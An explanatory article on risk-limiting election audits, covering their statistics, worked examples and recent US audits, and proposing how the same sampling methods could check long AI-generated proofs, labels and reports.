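# Risk-limiting election audits as a model for checking AI-written proofs, code and research

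## What a risk-limiting audit is and what it would mean to run one on AI work

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and research reports that are too long for anyone to check in full. Election officials have a similar problem with paper ballots. Scanners count them by the million but sometimes make mistakes, and counting every ballot by hand takes more time and staff than most elections can spare. A risk-limiting audit can check the scanners' count without repeating all of it. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election.

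Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the first risk-limiting audit procedures in 2008, and three California counties tried them that year. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and Rhode Island the second in 2020, according to *Risk-Limiting Audits*, an introduction by Verified Voting, an American non-profit that works on election technology. Running one on AI work would mean treating the conclusion of a long AI output as the reported winner and its many small parts (labels, program runs, proof steps) as the ballots.

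### The risk limit

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009), a report on those first California trials, gives the standard definition, which the American Statistical Association endorsed. An audit is risk-limiting if a wrong outcome has a large chance of triggering a full hand count, and if officials set the minimum for that chance in advance. The outcome means who won, not the exact tally, and it is wrong if a full hand count would overturn it. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of triggering a full hand count. The limit holds whether the cause is a bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud, as long as the paper ballots are a trustworthy record.

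A 10% risk limit means that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 10% chance of failing to correct it. Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out that this is different from the chance that the final result is wrong, which is how people often read it. Suppose officials audit 1,000 elections at a 10% limit, and the machines named the wrong winner in 10 of them. On average, the audits will miss at most one of those 10, so at most one of the 1,000 final results will be wrong, whereas someone who misread the limit would expect 100.

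The same arithmetic gives a worse result when the source is unreliable. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims and 950 are wrong. Audits at a 10% risk limit could accept as many as 95 of the wrong claims along with the 50 right ones. Nearly two thirds of the accepted claims would then be false, even though every audit met its limit. The risk limit describes how well the audit catches wrong claims, but how far to trust a claim that has passed also depends on how often the source gets such claims wrong, which may be unknown for a new kind of AI work.

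An election audit protects correct outcomes because officials replace the reported winner only after a full hand count has shown someone else ahead. Hall and colleagues explain that overturning a result on statistical evidence from a sample alone is generally illegal and could turn a right outcome into a wrong one.

### Pennsylvania's audit of the 2026 governor's race

The Associated Press called the Pennsylvania governor's race for Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, one minute after the polls closed on 3 November 2026, according to WPSU's *Pa. Gov. Shapiro wins second term against GOP challenger, state Treasurer Garrity* (2026). The reported outcome was that Shapiro had beaten Stacy Garrity, and the state audited that outcome because no other statewide office was contested.

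Pennsylvania's auditors sample batches of ballots, such as all those from one precinct, and compare the totals for each batch, while some other states sample single ballots. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audit Workgroup Report on Risk Limiting Audits* (2022) gives ballot secrecy as the reason. Officials can compare a single ballot with the machine's reading of it only if the paper has a serial number. Most Pennsylvanians vote in person, and if a polling-place scanner numbered ballots in sequence, someone could trace a ballot back to its voter.

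According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Auditing Election Results*, the audit began with two spreadsheets from each county. The ballot manifest lists every batch and the number of ballots in it, and the other spreadsheet gives the machine count for each candidate in each batch. Counties uploaded both to Arlo, an open-source program that administers the audit. Because a county hands in its totals before it learns which ones will be checked, it cannot adjust those totals to pass. For the 2025 audit, the state also published a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. Both fingerprints are in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 4, 2025 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2025).

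On 13 November, ten department employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to generate a 20-digit number (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026). They entered it into Arlo, which used it to select the batches. The batches came from eight of the state's 67 counties: Allegheny, Bucks, Delaware, Lancaster, Luzerne, Montgomery, Somerset and Tioga.

Officials in the eight counties then fetched the boxes and counted the votes for governor in each selected batch by hand. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Risk Limiting Audit Directive* (2022) calls for bipartisan teams, recommends three people per team and requires at least two to review each ballot. The teams entered their tallies into Arlo, which compared them with the machine totals and calculated whether the evidence was strong enough to stop. If the evidence had been too weak, an audit of this type would have moved to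 a second round of batches and, as a last resort, a count of every ballot. The department has marked both the hand tallies and the analysis as complete. WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026) reported that all the counties had certified their results by 24 November.

Earlier audits in the state found few discrepancies. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audit Confirms Accuracy of 2023 Municipal General Election* (2023) reports 24 among the 201,715 votes reviewed in 105 batches, or about one in 8,400. The department's *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election* (2024) reports six in more than 37,000 ballots, the largest of which changed a total by two votes. The department attributes most of these discrepancies to stray or unclear marks and to mistakes in the hand count. Both audits confirmed the reported winner.

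The audit of the governor's race checked only that race. Some of the same Lancaster County ballots also included a state House contest that the Democrat won by 30 votes out of 28,560, and the county held a recount for it. A close contest leaves little room for error, so a sample that is ample for one claim can be useless for another that depends on the same ballots.

Pennsylvania also runs an older check, under a 1980 law, in which each county recounts 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer. The law gives no guidance on when to enlarge that sample. Hall and colleagues argue that fixed audits of this kind do not control risk, because the protection comes from the rule for continuing the count, whatever the size of the first sample. Verified Voting's *State Summary* classes the state's newer audit as risk-limiting but notes that the state's directive does not address whether the result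 is binding. Without a firm commitment to a full count, officials do not have to act on the risk limit.

Texas began its first statewide audit in the same month. Two 2021 laws required it and gave the state five years to prepare. It covered the US Senate race, in which the reported winner, the Democrat James Talarico, led the Republican Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Officials rolled their dice on a livestream on 18 November. Texas Border Business (2026) counts 16 other states with similar audits. In Georgia, one of those states, all 159 counties took part in an audit of two races after the May 2026 primary. The audit had a 5% risk limit and confirmed both outcomes, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces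 Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

### From finding errors to limiting risk

Before Stark's work, the statistics of election audits mostly dealt with how large a sample must be to have a high chance of containing at least one error if the reported outcome is wrong. Hall and colleagues call this the detection paradigm and grant that it makes sense in some cases. A touchscreen voting machine with a perfect paper trail should agree with the paper exactly, so a single mismatch is a sign of serious trouble and a reason to examine everything.

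Hand-marked ballots are different because a scanner and a human auditor can read the same mark differently, for example when a voter presses too lightly or rests the pen on one name before choosing another. Suppose that this happens on one ballot in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 ballots then has a 95% chance of containing at least one such error, even if the election was sound. If officials counted every ballot whenever they found an error, nearly every large audit would end in a full count and sampling would save no work. Under that rule, the 24 discrepancies of 2023 would have obliged Pennsylvania to hand-count a race statewide even though the reported winner had won. But if officials only noted the error and stopped, they would have no assurance about the winner.

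Stark and his colleagues asked instead for a large chance of a full count whenever the outcome is wrong. To avoid a full count every time, auditors need a way to judge how strongly a sample supports the outcome, given the errors in it. Hall and colleagues' test is whether the audit would very probably have found more error if the outcome were wrong. Suppose the reported winner could have lost only if the machines misread at least one ballot in 20. If the outcome is wrong, a random sample of 300 ballots should contain at least 15 or so misread ones. Auditors who find only two can stop, because a sample would have so few errors less than once in 10,000 times if the outcome were wrong. If they found 14, they would have to keep drawing ballots, because a wrong outcome could easily produce that many.

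Anyone who audits AI work will need this second approach. A long report or a set of 10,000 machine-made labels will almost certainly contain some mistakes, so the reader wants to know whether there are enough of the right kind to overturn the conclusion.

The four trials of 2008 took place in Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties. Hall and colleagues reported that the trials were hard to carry out, and judged the methods of the time too complex for routine use on a large scale. One of the main obstacles was that commercial election software did not readily export its vote totals in a form the auditors could use. Pennsylvania's two spreadsheets are an example of a solution. AI work has the same obstacle wherever a system delivers a conclusion without an itemised list of the judgements behind it, because auditors need such a list to draw a random sample.

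### What "outcome" means here

Machine learning uses the word "outcome" differently from auditing. In outcome-based training, developers reward a model when its final answer is right, whatever steps it took to get there, so they need an answer key or an automatic test. Auditors have no answer key for the final claim. They check a sample of the parts to learn whether that claim holds, and they do not change the model.

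An audit also differs from an accuracy score, which measures the share of the output that is right. The outcome can be wrong even when the score is high. If the reported result for 10,000 ballots is 5,050 to 4,950, and the scanner gave the winner just 51 votes that belonged to the loser, the true count is 4,999 to 5,001. The wrong person takes office, although the scanner read 99.49% of the ballots correctly. If the reported result is instead 7,000 to 3,000, and the scanner misread 1,000 ballots, all in the winner's favour, the true count is 6,000 to 4,000. The right person won, although the scanner was only 90% accurate, which is very poor for a scanner.

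Even if a developer reports that a system labels documents with 99% accuracy, a conclusion drawn from those labels can be false if the result was close and most of the errors favored that conclusion.

### The same steps on a piece of AI work

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 court rulings in disputes between landlords and tenants, labels each one by who won, and reports that tenants won 5,600 and landlords won 4,400. This is about as close to an election as AI work gets. The reported outcome is that tenants won most of the cases. Each labelled ruling is a unit, an item that auditors can draw and check.

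Hall and colleagues name three things that any hand check of an election needs: something to check, something to check it against, and an independent way of checking. Here the auditors would check the system's labels against the text of the rulings, and a lawyer would provide the independent check by reading each drawn ruling and deciding who won without relying on the label. The system's operators must hand over the complete list of labels before the draw, as Pennsylvania's counties do with theirs. The auditors would fix a risk limit, roll dice in front of witnesses to select rulings, and compare the lawyer's readings with the labels. They would stop once the sample made it very unlikely that tenants had in fact won half the cases or fewer. If the sample never provided that evidence, the lawyer and some colleagues would read all 10,000 rulings.

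That last step, the full check, is laborious for court rulings but possible. It may be impossible for much AI work, which is sampled because nobody could check all of it. Auditors can then decline to accept the claim instead. This preserves the risk limit, so a wrong claim still has at most a 10% chance, say, of being accepted. But correct claims lose their protection, because a true conclusion with an unlucky sample or a very narrow lead would stay unaccepted, with no full check to confirm it. Election officials could not leave a result unaccepted, because somebody has to take office in January. A research finding can usually wait, but a team that needs the answer by Friday will be tempted to accept it anyway, so the auditors should decide before drawing the sample what happens if the evidence falls short.

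## How the audit decides when it may stop

Arlo calculated whether Pennsylvania's auditors could stop, and this calculation can be simple. Lindeman and Stark published two stopping rules that an observer can follow with pencil and paper, both with a risk limit of 10%. One is for a ballot-polling audit, which looks only at what the drawn ballots show. The other is for a comparison audit, which compares each drawn ballot with the machine's reading of it.

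### The ballot-polling rule

The polling rule applies when the reported winner has more than half of the valid votes. Auditors need two numbers before they start. The first, s, is the winner's reported share of the valid votes. The second, t, is a small allowance, such as one percentage point, in case the true share is slightly lower than the reported one. The difference s − t must still be above 50%. The auditors then keep a running score, T:

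1. Set T to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from the whole pile, including any ballots drawn before.
3. If the ballot has no valid vote, leave T alone and draw again.
4. If it has a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by 2(s − t).
5. If it has a valid vote for anyone else, multiply T by 2(1 − (s − t)).
6. If T is above 9.9, stop and accept the reported outcome. If T is below 0.011, count every ballot by hand. Otherwise, draw again.

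Suppose the winner reportedly has 60% of the vote and t is one point, so s − t is 59%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.18, and each ballot for someone else multiplies it by 0.82. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, T rises from 8.6 after the 13th ballot to 1.18¹⁴, or 10.15, after the 14th, and the audit stops.

T is the probability of drawing the sampled ballots if the winner has 59% of the vote, divided by the probability of drawing them if the race is a tie. The multiplier 1.18 is therefore 59% divided by 50%. A T of 10 means the sample is ten times as likely if the winner has 59% as it is if the race is a tie.

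A candidate with 60% of the vote would get fourteen straight ballots less than once in 1,000 tries. In a typical sample, ballots for the losing candidates lower T, so it grows by only about 2% per ballot on average and takes about 115 ballots to pass 9.9. Lindeman and Stark put the expected sample at 120 ballots when the winner's true share is 60%, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%.

The lower threshold spares the auditors a long sample that is unlikely to confirm the result. If the winner's true share is at least s − t, there is at most a 1% chance that T falls below 0.011 and triggers an unnecessary full hand count. A larger t reduces that chance, but the audit then examines more ballots on average.

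### The comparison rule

A comparison audit needs the machine's reading of every ballot. Before drawing any ballots, the auditors add up those readings and check that they produce the reported totals. If the totals don't match, the audit can't proceed, because the readings would be evidence about a different result from the one reported.

The auditors then draw ballots and look for two kinds of error. An overstatement makes the reported margin too large. The margin is one vote too large if the scanner recorded no vote on a ballot marked for the loser, and two votes too large if it counted a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. An understatement makes the margin too small. According to Lindeman and Stark, one-vote errors are normal on hand-marked paper, but two-vote overstatements should be rare, since a working scanner should not count one candidate's vote for another.

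Their rule lets the audit stop when

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

where

- n is the number of ballots examined so far;
- m is the diluted margin, the smallest reported margin in votes divided by all ballots cast;
- o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements in the sample;
- u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote understatements in the sample.

Suppose voters cast 10,000 ballots, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The diluted margin is 500/10,000, or 5%. If the sample contains no errors, the audit can stop after 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots. If the only error is a one-vote overstatement, that number rises to 124, and if it is a two-vote overstatement, to 236. If the only error is a one-vote understatement, the number falls to 80.

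The 96 is based on how many ballots must contain errors if the outcome is wrong. Those errors must add up to at least 500 votes, and one ballot can contribute at most two, so at least 250 of the 10,000 ballots, or one in 40, must contain an error. The chance of drawing 91 ballots and missing all of the bad ones is (39/40)⁹¹, which is just under 10%. The rule requires about five more ballots than that. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, explains that without the extra ballots, a single two-vote overstatement would force a full hand count, however many clean ballots followed it. Such a discrepancy can turn up in a sound election because auditors sometimes fetch the wrong ballot.

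The last coefficient in the published rule, 4.4, appears to be a mistake. With that number, one two-vote understatement subtracts about 6.2 from 4.8, and the audit could stop at once, whatever the margin. The course notes give the formula that the rule approximates. The audit may stop when P is at or below the risk limit, where

P = (1 − m/2γ)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − 1/2γ)^o₁ × (1 − 1/γ)^o₂ × (1 + 1/2γ)^u₁ × (1 + 1/γ)^u₂]

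and γ is a number slightly above 1 that provides the insurance. Lindeman and Stark set it at 1.03905. Working the coefficients out from this formula gives their 4.8, 1.4, 5 and 0.6, but it gives about 1 where they print 4.4. Auditors who expect to meet two-vote understatements should use the formula.

Lindeman and Stark describe a comparison audit of the November 2011 mayor's race in Merced County, California, which had a diluted margin of 2.7%. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so the county made digital images of all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret them. His totals were slightly higher than the official ones but gave the same winner. The auditors then drew 198 ballots and compared each with Wang's reading. All of them matched, which confirmed the official winner too, because two counts that name the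 same winner are either both right or both wrong. If the two counts had named different winners, the county would have had to count every ballot by hand. When an AI system delivers only a conclusion, auditors could similarly have a second system produce the itemised judgements.

### How the sample grows as the margin shrinks

Suppose every ballot has a valid vote for one of two candidates, so a winner with 60% has a margin of 20%. The table compares the sample sizes Lindeman and Stark expect for a polling audit with those their comparison rule requires when the sample shows no discrepancies, both at a 10% risk limit.

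| Winner's share | Margin | Ballot polling | Comparison, no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin doubles the work of a comparison audit and roughly quadruples the work of a polling audit.

Polling needs many ballots because a sample of votes is noisy. With a margin of 4%, the winner should lead by about four votes in a sample of 100, but chance commonly shifts the lead by ten votes either way. In a sample of 10,000, the expected lead is 400 votes and the usual shift is only 100. The lead grows in proportion to the sample size n, and the noise in proportion to √n. For the lead to stand out, n × m must be several times √n, where m is the margin, so n must be some multiple of 1/m². At a 10% risk limit, the multiple is about 4.6 if the auditors know the true share and set the allowance t to zero, which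 comes to about 2,900 ballots for a 52% winner. Lindeman and Stark's figure is higher because an allowance of one point uses up half of the two points by which the winner's share exceeds 50%.

Comparison audits avoid most of this noise. A ballot for the loser is no evidence against the outcome if the machine also read it as a vote for the loser. Only the machine's errors count, and a good scanner makes few of them. The auditors need to draw just enough ballots to be fairly sure of finding some errors if the outcome is wrong. A wrong outcome requires errors on at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots, so the number of draws needed to find them is proportional to 1/m.

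In *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, Stark (2023) puts the expected sample at 2,300 ballots for a polling audit and 125 for a comparison audit, given a margin of 5% and a stricter risk limit of 5%. With a margin of 1% and a risk limit of 10%, a polling audit would need at least 46,000 ballots, while a comparison audit that found no discrepancies would need 480. Comparison audits need fewer ballots because they use an itemised list of the machine's readings. The 10,000 court rulings in the first section have a margin of 12%, so with such a list it would be enough to check 40 rulings if none showed a discrepancy, compared with about 320 without one.

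The total number of ballots hardly affects how many the audit must check. It enters the rules only as the denominator of the margin. A random ballot reflects the pile's mix of votes or rate of error equally well whether the pile holds 100,000 ballots or ten million. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and the machine count showed Barack Obama with 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit could have confirmed his win there with about 97 ballots, roughly 24 of them from Los Angeles County. If he had won by only 52% to 48%, the expected number would have been 3,860 ballots, or about 0.03% of the total.

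The number of ballots cast does matter when a contest is small and close. If a town casts 3,000 ballots and elects a mayor with 52% of the vote, a polling audit would take 3,860 draws on average, so the town might as well count every ballot.

### Why auditors may look after every ballot

Both rules let auditors check the evidence after each ballot and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This would be invalid with an ordinary significance test, which limits the chance of a false positive only if it is run once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Running it after every ballot and stopping at the first favourable result gives a false positive many chances to occur.

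Auditors can safely check T after each ballot because it behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each ballot, at even odds, that it will show a vote for the reported winner. When s − t is 59%, the gambler stakes 18% of the current fortune each time. A vote for the reported winner multiplies the fortune by 1.18, and a vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The polling rule updates T with the same arithmetic, so T is the gambler's fortune.

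Write q for s − t, and let p be the reported winner's true share of the valid votes. On average, the next valid vote multiplies T by

p × 2q + (1 − p) × 2(1 − q).

If the race was really a tie, p is 1/2 and the expression equals q + (1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair. If the reported winner lost, p is below 1/2 and q is above 1/2, so the average multiplier is below 1 and the gambler tends to lose money. The game is therefore fair or unfavourable when the reported outcome is wrong.

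Suppose the gambler plans to quit on first reaching 1/α dollars, where α is the risk limit, or otherwise when the game ends. No plan for quitting can make a fair game profitable on average, so the expected final fortune is at most the one dollar that the gambler started with. Let R be the probability of ever reaching 1/α. In those cases the gambler leaves with at least 1/α dollars, and in all other cases with at least nothing, because no bet can take the fortune below zero. It follows that

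1 ≥ expected final fortune ≥ R × (1/α), and so R ≤ α.

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten. Auditors with a 10% risk limit can therefore accept an outcome when T reaches 10, and they will have at most a 10% chance of accepting a wrong one, however often they check T. A test with this property is called anytime-valid. Lindeman and Stark can use 9.9 because they also make the gambler quit if the dollar shrinks to $0.011. In a tied race, about one gambler in ten leaves with $9.90 and the other nine leave with about a cent each, so the average is still one dollar.

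The formula for comparison audits works the same way. The gambler bets that the machine read each ballot correctly, and 1/P is the gambler's fortune. In the example with a 5% margin, each clean ballot increases the fortune by about 2.5%. A two-vote overstatement reduces it by 96%, and without γ the fortune would fall to zero.

Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) note in *RiLACS* that the earliest risk-limiting audits did not use anytime-valid tests, but most methods since about 2009 have. With these tests, auditors can keep sampling past the threshold for extra assurance, or switch to a full hand count at any point, without raising the risk.

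The freedom to stop depends on checking the ballots in random order. To save walking, officials often draw a few hundred ballot numbers at once and sort them by precinct before fetching the ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that officials must then check the whole set before deciding whether to stop. Otherwise the precincts at the front of the list would count for more than those at the back.

### Choosing how much to bet

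The guarantee holds for any stake the gambler can afford, as long as the gambler chooses it before seeing the next ballot. A poor choice can make the audit much longer without making a wrong outcome more likely to pass.

Suppose the machines reported 60% for a winner who really received 52%. The polling rule still stakes 18% on every ballot, which is far too much for such a narrow lead, so T shrinks by about 0.9% per ballot on average. After about 500 ballots, T will typically have fallen below 0.011, and officials will have to count every ballot even though the reported outcome is right.

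Stark's ALPHA test ("audit that learns from previously hand-audited ballots") deals with this by changing the stake as the audit goes along. Its estimate of the reported winner's share starts at an assumed value, usually the reported share, and moves towards the share in the sample so far. The auditors decide beforehand how quickly it moves. If they give the reported 60% the same weight as 100 ballots, and 52 of the first 100 drawn are for the winner, the next stake is based on an estimate of 56%. The estimate uses only ballots already examined and always stays above one half, so the game remains fair or unfavourable whenever the reported outcome is wrong.

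Stark simulated races with 100,000 ballots, a tenth of them blank, in which the winner had 50.5% of the valid votes. When the test started from a share of 60% and never revised it, the audit examined about 93,000 ballots on average. With a version that quickly revised the share, it examined 48,000. When the starting share was correct, the quickly revised version needed more ballots than the fixed one, about 46,500 compared with 37,100.

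Another solution, from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, is to divide the first dollar among many gamblers who each bet a different fraction of their share. Those who bet badly lose their share, and those who happen to bet well end up with most of the money. The auditors then need only the name of the reported winner, not the reported totals. This could suit an AI claim such as "most of these cases favoured tenants", where the system gives no figure that anyone trusts.

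### Turning an outcome into assertions

Each audit so far has tested one comparison between two sides. Many outcomes are more complicated, because a candidate may have to beat six rivals or win a two-thirds majority, or voters may rank the candidates. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced SHANGRLA, a framework that reduces all these cases to one kind of question.

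The auditors first write down a set of assertions which, if all true, guarantee the reported outcome. For each assertion, they choose a scoring rule under which the assertion is true exactly when the average score over all ballots is above one half. To test whether Alice beat Bob, a ballot for Alice scores 1, a ballot for Bob scores 0, and any other ballot scores 1/2. In the example with 4,000 votes for Alice, 3,500 for Bob and 2,500 other ballots, the average is (4,000 + 1,250)/10,000, or 0.525. The opposite claim, that the average is one half or less, is called the "half-average null". The auditors try to reject it with an anytime-valid test such as ALPHA.

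Scores can take values other than 0, 1/2 and 1. If a measure needs two thirds of the valid votes to pass, a yes vote scores 3/4, a no vote 0 and a blank ballot 1/2. When exactly two thirds of the valid votes are yes, their average score is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so any larger share raises the average above 1/2.

Comparison audits fit the same scheme. The auditors score each ballot by its error, scaled so that the average score is above one half exactly when the errors are too small to change the outcome. With a margin of 5%, a correctly read ballot scores about 0.513, a one-vote overstatement about 0.256 and a two-vote overstatement 0. A long run of 0.513s is convincing evidence that the average is above one half because the scores vary so little. The same statistical test therefore works for both polling and comparison audits, and improving it helps every kind of audit.

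When several candidates compete for one seat, the audit needs one assertion per rival, stating that the winner got more votes than that rival. Waudby-Smith and colleagues used the 2019 federal election in the Canadian district of Waterloo as an example. The Liberal candidate won with 31,085 of 63,708 votes, short of a majority. Their simulated polling audit confirmed all six assertions, one for each rival party and one for the independents, after about 160 ballots.

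An audit can test several assertions without using a stricter standard for each, because it accepts the outcome only if every assertion passes. If the outcome is wrong, at least one assertion is false, and the audit would have to pass it to accept the outcome. The chance of passing that false assertion is at most α, so the chance of accepting the wrong outcome is also at most α. A stricter standard is usually needed when researchers test several claims and announce any that pass. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses this way at the 5% level has a 64% chance of announcing at least one, if the tests are independent.

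The argument depends on having a reported outcome before the audit begins. Waudby-Smith and colleagues contrast this with sampling ballots to find out who won before anyone has announced a result. That procedure does need a correction, and they suggest dividing α by the number of assertions. A team that samples an AI system's work to see which conclusions the work supports also needs a correction, because the team has stated no claim in advance.

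All the assertions can share one sample. In the procedure described in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021), the auditors score each drawn ballot for every assertion still on the list, cross off an assertion when it passes, and stop when the list is empty. The number of ballots they must draw therefore depends on the assertion that needs the most. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) gives an example from a 2021 Minneapolis election, with four assertions that need 20, 35, 27 and 69 ballots. The audit needs 69 ballots in total, because the same sample also settles the other three assertions.

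A single assertion with a small margin can greatly increase the number of ballots an audit must examine. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) estimates the work needed for a batch comparison audit of Israel's 2021 parliamentary election, in which the assertions concern how many seats each party won. The audit would have had to examine 85% of the ballots, but about 32% would have been enough if it hadn't had to check one assertion with a margin of 367 ballots.

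An outcome may also follow from several sets of assertions, some of which take less work to test than others. For ranked ballots, the assertions that Stark describes are sufficient for the reported winner to have won, but not necessary. If one of them is false, the audit goes to a full hand count even if the reported winner did win. A poor choice of assertions therefore adds work, as a bad bet does. The method also needs claims that can be written as averages, and many claims about AI work cannot be, as the next section discusses.

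### Limited errors and small units

Every calculation above relies on a limit to how much error one ballot can contain, which is two votes in a two-candidate race. Stark calls the existence of such a limit "key to auditing". Without one, a single sheet of paper among 10,000 could contain an error of 500 votes. A sample of 96 would miss that sheet 99% of the time, and the auditors would see a perfect sample from an election with the wrong winner. No small sample could rule this out, whatever statistical method the auditors used.

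The limit is also why sampling single ballots takes less counting than sampling batches of ballots. In the example with 10,000 ballots and a margin of 500 votes, suppose officials store the ballots in 100 batches of 100. One batch can contain up to 200 votes of error, so three bad batches could change the winner. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of those three, auditors would have to draw 54 batches and count 5,400 ballots. If they draw single ballots instead, they need only 91 for the same assurance. Lindeman and Stark say that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

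Georgia's audit of its 2022 race for secretary of state shows how auditing in large units increases the amount of counting. The diluted margin was 9.2%, and officials hand-counted whole batches containing more than 231,000 ballot cards, the individual sheets that make up ballots. Stark estimates that an efficient batch comparison at a 5% risk limit would have needed about 103,000 cards. His own method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. He also disputes the state's claim that the audit was risk-limiting.

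ONEAudit reduces the work by using the same batch totals, but it checks single cards. Suppose a precinct reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob. The auditors pretend that the machine read every card in that precinct as 0.8 of a vote for Alice, which is the precinct's average when a vote for Bob counts as −1. If they draw a card and find a vote for Alice, the invented reading understated her margin by 0.2. If they find a vote for Bob, it overstated her margin by 1.8. Individual readings are nearly always wrong, but the errors cancel out over the precinct if its total is right. The invented readings add up to the same result as the real ones, so the total overstatement is the same, and auditing either set is an equally valid test of the outcome.

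ONEAudit works best when each batch is lopsided, because the batch average is then close to most of the individual votes. In Stark's example, there are 20,000 cards and a 5% margin, and the machines provide individual readings for half the cards and only precinct totals for the rest. If each of these precincts splits 900 to 100, with some favoring each candidate, ONEAudit needs about 800 cards. If each splits 990 to 10, it needs about 170, close to the 125 that a full comparison audit needs. The method helps little when precincts are evenly divided. In Georgia, plain ballot polling would have needed about 700 cards, fewer than ONEAudit with the settings Stark tested. He expects a better choice of test to close that gap.

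Pennsylvania could use either approach to avoid counting whole batches, without putting a serial number on anyone's ballot.

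## Stating the claim and finding how much error it can absorb

Election auditors start with a testable claim, because the law defines how votes decide the winner and the reported totals give the margin. An AI system usually delivers its conclusion in prose, so anyone auditing it first has to restate the conclusion as a function of units they can check, then find the smallest number of wrong units that would make it false. That number largely determines how many units they must check, and for some conclusions it makes sampling useless.

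In the court-rulings example, an AI system labelled 5,600 of 10,000 rulings as tenant wins. The claim that tenants won most of the cases is false only if at least 600 labels wrongly favour tenants. The claim that they won more than 55% can be false with 100 such labels, and the claim that they won exactly 5,600 can be false with one. A report could easily make all three claims from the same labels, so the auditors should decide which one they are testing before they draw the sample. They also need a definition of "usually" before they can audit a claim such as "tenants usually win".

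These counts assume that all the errors point the same way. Random errors would partly cancel out, but an AI system can misread one kind of ruling the same way every time. It might take "appeal dismissed" to mean that the landlord lost, even when the tenant had brought the appeal.

### Averages and thresholds

A claim about a share can be written as one of the assertions described in the previous section. To test whether tenants won more than 55% of the cases, the auditors score a ruling for the tenant as 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and a ruling for the landlord as 0.

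Averages of amounts need more care, because a single unit can contain a large error. Suppose the system also reports that the 5,600 successful tenants received $3,000 each on average, and the claim under audit is that the true average is above $2,500. For the claim to be false, the system must have overstated the awards by at least $2.8 million in total. If the system misses the decimal point in "$3,000.00", it records the award as $300,000. Ten such errors would be enough to make the claim false, and a random sample of 300 of these rulings would miss all ten more than half the time.

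The auditors could test a claim about the median instead, such as "more than half of these tenants received over $2,500". Each misread award then counts as one wrong unit, however large the mistake. If they need the average itself, they can use the reported amounts to decide which awards to check. The system cannot have overstated an award by more than the amount it reported, so most of the possible overstatement is in the awards it reported as large.

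### Units of unequal weight

Financial auditors commonly use reported amounts in this way. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapt the election method to a company's accounts. Each transaction i has a reported value, and its weight π(i) is that value divided by the total of all reported values. An auditor who examines the transaction learns f(i), the fraction of its reported value that is wrong, which lies between 0 and 1. The fraction of all the money that the company has misstated is then

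m* = π(1)f(1) + π(2)f(2) + … + π(N)f(N).

Shekhar and colleagues define a risk-limiting financial audit as a procedure that produces a range of values no wider than a chosen ε that contains m* with probability at least 1 − δ. An election audit tests an announced result, whereas this procedure estimates how much is wrong. An auditor can turn the estimate into a test by checking whether the whole range lies below the largest misstatement the claim can absorb.

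Suppose a company reports $100 million in 10,000 transactions. Ten of them are worth $5 million each, and the other 9,990 share the remaining $50 million equally. An auditor who wanted to be certain of m* to within 5% would work down from the largest transaction until the rest came to less than $5 million, which would mean examining about 9,000 transactions. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk can draw transactions at random instead. If every transaction is equally likely to be drawn, a sample of 100 will miss all ten large ones about 90% of the time. If the chance of drawing a transaction is proportional to its value, about half of the draws will be large ones. After 59 such draws without an error, the auditor could conclude that the company has misstated less than 5% of the money, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

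Drawing some transactions more often than others would normally distort the estimate. Shekhar and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each f(i) by π(i) and dividing by the chance of drawing that transaction. If a transaction accounts for 5% of the money and has a 5% chance of being drawn, its misstated fraction counts once. If the auditor doubles that chance, the fraction counts half as much. The estimate is right on average for any set of chances, as long as the auditor fixes them before each draw and gives some chance to every transaction that could contain an error.

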